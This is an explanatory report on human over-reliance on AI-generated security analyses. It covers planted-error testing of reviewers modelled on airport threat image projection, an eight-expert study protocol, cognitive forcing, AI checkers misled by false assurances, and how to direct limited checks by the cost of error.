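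A score based on known vulnerabilities measures the tools, not the people who review their output. It also doesn't account for invented threats or unlisted weaknesses. To test reviewers, a researcher could delete a known threat from the AI-generated draft, or add a claim that the running application disproves, and see who notices.

Automatic scanners are another possible source for an answer key, but they aren't enough on their own. They flag departures from a rule, which an attacker may or may not be able to exploit. Shaw ran three scanners on the same 1,196 AI-written files, and they reported between 10,753 and 14,033 problems each. About half of the tasks had asked for something insecure, such as an open port, so many of the findings showed only that a model had followed instructions. For a claim about a company's own system, it is usually better to inspect the setting or try the attack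 on a test copy.

### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used threat image projection to plant fictional weapons in live work. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was fictional. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears if the screener misses the fictional weapon.

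In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to insert a fictional weapon into 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many events they needed to measure a screener's ability, and whether the result predicts how well that person finds real weapons.

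About 100 images of fictional weapons per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This held as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of the weapons on average. When most screeners scored close to 100%, telling them apart took more images. A reliability of 0.9, which would be preferable if a low score could affect someone's job, required between 357 and 728 images.

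Screeners who scored better on fictional weapons were also more likely to find real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, auditors tried to get such items through the checkpoint, and the screeners found 79% of them. The odds of finding an item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional weapons than of the real ones, so a screener who finds 90% of the fictional weapons probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

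These data also lack a usable false-alarm rate. The system recorded hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would get a perfect score. A study of AI drafts has to include sound items as well as flawed ones so that it can measure false alarms.

The method suits alerts much better than threat models. At the airport's rate, an analyst who handles 100 alerts a day would see 100 planted ones in about seven weeks of work. A specialist who reviews three threat models a month, each with 30 entries, would need more than three years to see 100 planted entries. Threat modellers therefore need a separate exercise with a much higher share of errors.

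### Realism, expectations, consent and removal

A planted error is useful only if reviewers can't recognise it as planted. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images and found that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners can learn to look for such signs and score well without getting better at finding weapons.

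In a threat model, a change of writing style or a countermeasure the company never uses could give away a planted error. The best planted errors are probably mistakes the assistant made on earlier projects, adapted to the new system. Even a convincing planted error can differ from a natural one, though. Bono's planted misses were emails the agent had originally judged correctly, and 83% of unaided analysts recognised them as malicious. Emails that really fool an AI may also fool more unaided people, in which case deference would explain less of the damage.

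Reviewers also learn how often to expect errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. Readers have good reason to distrust an AI that is wrong on nearly half of the cases, so such a test may understate how much they defer in normal work. Airports deliberately plant fake threats for screeners to find, because people get worse at finding things that almost never appear. A security team can plant errors in AI-generated analyses too, but its catch rate then measures how reviewers perform when they expect errors. To learn what happens without planted errors, the team has to recheck a random sample of ordinary approvals.

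Reviewers should know that they may be tested, even if they don't know which items are false. The airport screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. Mbaka and Tuma asked their students for consent, gave those who refused the same small course credit, and explained the experiment afterwards. Employees may find it harder to refuse a request from their manager, so someone outside the reporting line should run the study and keep individual results out of performance reviews.

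Removing planted errors takes as much planning as inserting them. A bogus threat left in a real threat model could give developers weeks of unnecessary work. The people running the study should keep a list of every planted item, stop those items from reaching other systems, and check afterwards that none remain. They should never change the verdict on a real, unresolved attack. Airports make screeners examine a bag again after a fictional weapon disappears from the X-ray image, since the bag could contain a real one. A reviewer who finds a planted error should likewise finish reviewing the draft, because it may also contain errors that nobody planted.

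### What 20 planted errors can show

Suppose a team catches 4 of 20 planted errors. Its observed catch rate is 20%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so the team may be missing nearly all such errors or catching almost half. If the true rate were 6%, a team would catch four or more only about one time in 40, and if it were 44%, it would catch four or fewer about as rarely.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | Exact 95% interval |
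|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |

The calculation treats the 20 judgements as independent. If five people each reviewed the same four errors, one expert may have made all four catches, or everyone may have missed the same obscure flaw. The interval is then too narrow.

A low catch rate needs a comparison before it counts as evidence of deference. If a similar group without AI caught 12 of the same 20 errors, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.02). If that group caught 7, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time, and the more likely explanation would be that the errors were hard to catch.

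### A protocol for a company with eight experts

A company that wants to test a threat-modelling assistant will probably have only a handful of qualified people. The following plan uses eight experts and two of the company's existing systems that none of them have worked on. Each expert reviews one system with the assistant and the other without it.

1. Fix the assistant's model version, prompts and settings, and record them with the date. Gomes and colleagues recommend making these details visible as part of the research method, and a later version of the assistant may behave quite differently.

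2. Ask two specialists who won't take part as reviewers to prepare 30 claims for each system, 20 sound and 10 flawed. They should take the flaws from the assistant's real mistakes where possible. Each flawed claim must be one that a reviewer can disprove from the available documents, settings or test copy. The specialists check every answer separately and drop any claim on which they disagree.

3. Prepare two versions of each list. One looks exactly like the assistant's normal output, with its explanations and severity ratings. The other contains the same claims in plain sentences, with no author, explanation or rating. Both come with the same system documents.

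4. Try the material on one colleague outside the panel who thinks aloud while working. This should reveal unclear claims and flaws that are obvious for the wrong reason.

5. Tell the eight experts that both lists contain some false claims, but not how many. Explain what the software will record, obtain their consent and promise that managers will see only group results.

6. Assign the experts at random so that four review the first system with the assistant's version and the second with the plain version, while the other four do the reverse. Half of each group starts with the assistant. The experts work separately and don't discuss the claims until everyone has finished.

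7. Require an explicit "accept" or "reject" and a one-sentence reason for every claim, with nothing filled in beforehand. Record which documents and settings each expert opens.

8. Test omissions separately on a third system. Remove six known threats from the assistant's draft, then have four experts extend the draft while the other four start from a blank page with the same amount of time. Compare how many of the six each group finds.

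9. Afterwards, show the experts the right answers and ask about the flawed claims they accepted. Delete the test lists and confirm that no planted claim has reached a real project.

It would be evidence of deference if experts accepted many more of the same flawed claims from the assistant than from the plain list, usually without opening the document that disproves them. In that case, they would be relying on the assistant's presentation instead of checking the claims.

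Each version produces 80 judgements of flawed claims. Suppose the experts accept 48 (60%) from the assistant and 24 (30%) from the plain list. Because one person's judgements aren't independent, counting people is safer than treating the 80 judgements as separate trials. The company could decide in advance to conclude that the assistant raises acceptance only if at least seven of the eight experts accept more flawed claims with it. If the assistant made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 4% of the time. If it doubled acceptance from 30% to 60%, the test would detect that about three times in four. It could easily miss smaller effects, so a negative result wouldn't rule out deference.

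The other results help to explain the cause:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Experts accept many flawed claims in both versions | They lack the knowledge or documents to reject them |
| They accept more flawed claims with the assistant, after opening the disproving document | The assistant's explanation misled them, or they misread the document |
| They accept more sound claims with the assistant but no more flawed ones | The assistant helps them judge |
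| They accept more sound and more flawed claims with the assistant | They have become readier to say yes |
| Those who extend the draft find fewer missing threats than those with a blank page | The draft narrows their search |

The plan doesn't separate the effect of the AI's name from that of its explanations or ratings. If the two versions give different results, a second round could show everyone the full text and reveal the author to only half of them. The results also wouldn't be a sound estimate of how many errors the company's reviewers catch in daily work, because a third of the claims are false and everyone knows it is a test. They would be too imprecise to rank the experts, since someone who catches 2 of the 10 flawed claims in the assistant's version could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

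## Review procedures meant to reduce uncritical acceptance

If a company finds that its reviewers defer to the AI, it can change when they see the AI's answer, what the tool shows them, or who else checks the draft. Most experiments on these changes used laypeople. Nearly all of the changes take time, and some also lead people to reject good advice.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Independent-first review is one way to do this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. In the ordinary versions, workers saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing versions, they had to answer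 first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it, depending on the version.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Forcing barely changed the overall score. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing, so forcing seems to have reduced their use of good advice as well as bad.

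The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer independent-first review to a 30-second wait. In security work, they would take very different amounts of time. The wait would add more than three hours to a queue of 400 alerts, while an independent first threat model could take as long as writing one without AI. A team could save time by asking reviewers for their own first answer only on the most important part, such as the severity rating.

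Participants found the forcing versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often, though that difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. If reviewers choose the procedure they prefer, they may therefore let more errors through.

Forcing questions don't always help, either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online participants review plans and drafts by GPT-4o, now an old model. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group got no questions. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer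 flawed drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants still found the questions about changes more helpful.

Even that result is uncertain. In an adjusted analysis, Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback, but the raw figures show the opposite. The differences between tasks are also reversed, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in the adjusted analysis.

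### Explanations, sources and confidence

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that explanations, which are meant to help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, can raise acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations help when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. In five studies, 731 online workers looked for the exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some workers also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze.

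The drawn path reduced acceptance of wrong exits in the largest mazes, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze 50 squares across. It did not measurably reduce acceptance in small and medium mazes. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. When the line changed colour after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw that version.

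A written explanation of why an attacker could submit code to a repository is like a path described in words, because security staff reviewing it still have to work out whether each step is possible. A link that opens the repository's protection settings is more like a path drawn as a line. Attaching such evidence takes developers some effort but saves reviewers time.

The comparison with the mazes is limited because every wrong path in them visibly crossed a wall, whereas a cited security source can be genuine and still not support the conclusion, as with the malware report in the university SOC. A useful citation has to show the evidence for the disputed step, which in that case was whether the malware was on the computer.

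Displaying the AI's confidence takes even less effort. One version of the meal experiment added a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the simulated AI was uncertain, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. Wording may matter more than numbers. *Is That Clear?* reports that first-person expressions of uncertainty can make people rely less on a language model's answers. This helps only if the model expresses uncertainty mainly when it is wrong. Otherwise, reviewers will also reject more valid threats.

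### Training

The evidence for training is weak, although a team needs to do it only once rather than for every draft. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which forcing people to think when they make a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Training also did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice.

Reviewers who often use AI still need training. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants who were more familiar with AI tools were less likely to revise their first opinion of a draft. They may have judged better the first time or stopped looking sooner. Teaching reviewers the facts they need, such as how GitHub's protection rules work, is more promising than general warnings, because without those facts they have no grounds for rejecting the bogus threat.

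### The Competence Shadow

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique treats the order of work as more important than the quality of the tool. In the paper's main safety-engineering example, a person working alone would find 85% of the hazards and an AI would find 65%. If the AI drafts the list and the person reviews it, four things reduce the number of further hazards the person finds:

| Mechanism | Assumed share of ability that remains |
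|---|---|
| The AI's categories narrow what the person considers | 0.8 |
| Checking the list takes time from searching for omissions | 0.3 |
| The person drops findings that the AI didn't list | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies these together, which gives about 0.10. The person would have found 85% of the hazards the AI missed, but now finds only about 8.6% of them:

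hazards found = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.10 × 0.85) = 0.68

The person and the AI together therefore find fewer hazards than the person would have found alone. Most of the loss comes from the 0.3 factor for search time. Siddique assumes that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. This is probably too pessimistic, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early.

Siddique compares this with three other ways to organise the work. The last two columns below show the results of the paper's formulas for one person, first with a full schedule and then with 40% less time.

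| Order of work | Siddique's figure | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person works alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, person reviews | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| People and AI work separately, then combine lists | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Person does the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Person works first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% | 90% | 67% |

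The figures in Siddique's comparison rest on different assumptions. The 88% assumes three people, while the 68% assumes one. The 68% also includes the shortened schedule, but the 90% for having the person work first does not, even though Siddique writes that time pressure affects that person's first analysis too. Having the person work first is clearly best with a full schedule, but it is no better than reviewing an AI draft if both have the same time cut, so a company that changes the order of work but keeps the shorter deadline may gain nothing.

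Siddique also derives the share of hazards an AI must find before reviewing its draft is as effective as working alone. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, but its formula and parameters yield 84%. Under these assumptions, the AI has to be almost as good as the person it assists.

The bounds follow mathematically from the assumptions, but Siddique chose the parameters for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI assistance lowered the performance of 758 consultants by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. This is evidence that assistance can do harm, but not that a different order of work would have prevented it. The model also counts only missed hazards and doesn't penalize bogus entries, so it is relevant to errors of omission but can't show which order would have caught the GitHub threat.

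### A second human reviewer

Adding a second person is a familiar safeguard, but by a rough estimate from Siddique's formulas, it helps much less than having people start without the AI's draft. If a second person reviews the same draft, the share of hazards found rises from 68% to about 71%. If two people with a full schedule work separately from the AI, they and the AI together find about 87%, and the second person again accounts for about three percentage points.

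A second reader of the draft may add even less in practice. The formula treats the two reviewers as independent, but the draft can lead both to miss the same things, just as GPT-4's highlighted labels drew the workers who labelled quotations towards the same answers. A second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review, so it makes sense for that person to start from the system's documents rather than from the draft, and to compare lists afterwards.

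### A second AI as the checker

An AI checker costs much less than a second person, but it can also defer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) studied language models that look for vulnerabilities with help from static analysis, which examines source code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. The researchers gave the models notes about the code, some true and some fabricated. The fabricated notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could detect both kinds by reading the function.

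False assurances did more harm than false alarms. In one comparison, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The model would look for the supposedly missing check, find it, and correctly clear the function.

Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances moved their verdicts about 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them about 6 points away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry averaged 16 points (95% interval 10 to 24) and appeared in six of the seven models, though its size varied. All seven came from Chinese companies and judged functions in isolation, so the figures may not apply to other leading models or to tools that can explore a whole program.

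Readers who are told that a check is missing have something to look for, but those told that it is present may assume the work is done. Lack of ability explains only part of the difference in responses to the two kinds of claim. When asked to verify each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It also wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings, so such a checker can remove good findings.

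Adding instructions to the main prompt did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to select it. On new functions, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes, much like independent-first review, also did little against false assurances.

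A separate verification step worked better. One request checked the notes against the code, and the main audit then received the results, including a list of contradicted claims. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% in a test planned in advance. The gain for Alibaba's qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant. The step doubles the number of requests but probably still costs less than an hour of a specialist's time.

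Security teams should probably worry that people show the same asymmetry Liu and Gao found, although the study didn't test people. Analysts in the university SOC agreed with every assurance that something was "harmless". Liu and Gao's results suggest having the checker concentrate on such assurances.

### Why agreement among AI raters is not enough

A panel of AI raters may look safer than a single checker. The evaluation of *ThreatForest* used three raters. One was told to be critical, one to penalise content that didn't fit the application, and one to look for missing or invented content. Their average pairwise agreement on the graded questions was 0.93. Another AI then reviewed their scores and could lower but not raise them.

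Giving raters different instructions doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose each of three raters misjudges 10% of threats. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of threats. If they share a gap in knowledge, all three could be wrong on the same 10%. They would then agree perfectly, but the agreement would only show that they have the same weakness. A reviewer who copies an AI also agrees without judging independently, but these raters can reach the same wrong answer without seeing one another's.

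This could have affected one of the evaluation's main comparisons. ThreatForest used a specialised text-matching program to link attack steps to a public catalogue of attack techniques, and the panel accepted 29% of the links. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the techniques itself, the panel accepted 63%. The raters came from the same model family as Claude, and the paper acknowledges that they might have shared its mistakes. They weren't simply generous, since they rejected most of the program's links, but they could still have missed the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

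The judge from another model family offers only limited reassurance. It came within one grade of the panel on nearly every graded judgement but matched it exactly only about half the time. On a five-grade scale, a judge that always answered "good" would be within one grade whenever the panel answered "excellent", "good" or "acceptable". The published results also did not rely on the planned review by human experts.

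Showing a human reviewer several AI opinions could also add pressure to agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that most studies give people advice from a single AI, so little is known about this effect. A team that uses several checkers should ideally use different kinds, such as a language model, a test that tries the attack, and a person who hasn't seen the draft.

### When deference is reasonable

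Reducing deference is not always worthwhile. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical treatment, fake reviews and loan defaults in which people working with an AI more accurate than they were did worse than the AI alone.

Suppose an AI classifies 95% of alerts correctly and an analyst 80%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 23% of alerts, and the AI will be right in about five out of six of those disagreements. If the analyst always overrules the AI when they disagree, accuracy will fall from 95% to 80%. The analyst should overrule it on the basis of information the AI lacks, such as the time of the nightly backup, but not because of a vague doubt.

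According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, some studies judge success by whether a person with AI does better than the person alone. By that standard, copying a good AI counts as success. That is sensible if only the result matters, but a company that adopts this standard should also compare the person with AI to the AI alone. If the two do equally well, the human review adds cost without improving the results.

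Deference is also more acceptable when a mistake is easy to undo. If an analyst wrongly accepts a suggestion to block an internet address for an hour, the team can remove the block, but wrongly closing an alert about a real intrusion gives the attacker time that the team can't recover.

Security teams usually don't have time to check everything. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, a team with 10,000 alerts a day would see about one real attack. Spending five minutes on each alert would take more than 100 analysts a full working day. Overloaded analysts already suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity, so a rule that requires a full check of everything will probably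 lead to quick approvals instead.

### Directing scarce checks by the cost of error

A team can decide where to check by estimating what each check is worth:

value of a check = chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error

The figures below are invented, with costs in hours of staff time.

| AI output | Chance it is wrong | Chance of catching it | Cost of the error | Value of a check | Cost of a check |
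|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" alert on a payment server | 0.5% | 80% | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| "Harmless" alert on a lobby display | 0.5% | 80% | 20 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Threat that would take an afternoon to fix | 10% | 80% | 4 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Complete threat list for a payment system | 30% | 40% | 300 | 36 | 16 |

This team would check every "harmless" verdict on the payment server. It would also run a separate search for threats missing from the payment system's list, even though this takes two working days and often fails. It would generally accept the other two outputs without a full check. The entry most likely to be bogus in this example doesn't justify a full check, because acting on it takes little effort.

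Making checks quicker makes more of them worthwhile. If a link to the right setting cuts the check on the afternoon's fix from 30 minutes to 10, that check becomes worth doing too. Reviewers also need to know which items matter and have time for them. In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

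The AI should not decide which of its own outputs people check. If only items it rates "high" go to a specialist, a serious flaw that it wrongly rates "low" will escape review. The team should choose what to check using facts that don't come from the AI, such as which servers hold payment data or face the internet. It also needs to recheck an unpredictable sample of everything else to estimate the error rates in the table. This sample also matters because an attacker may target the lobby display because nobody is watching it.
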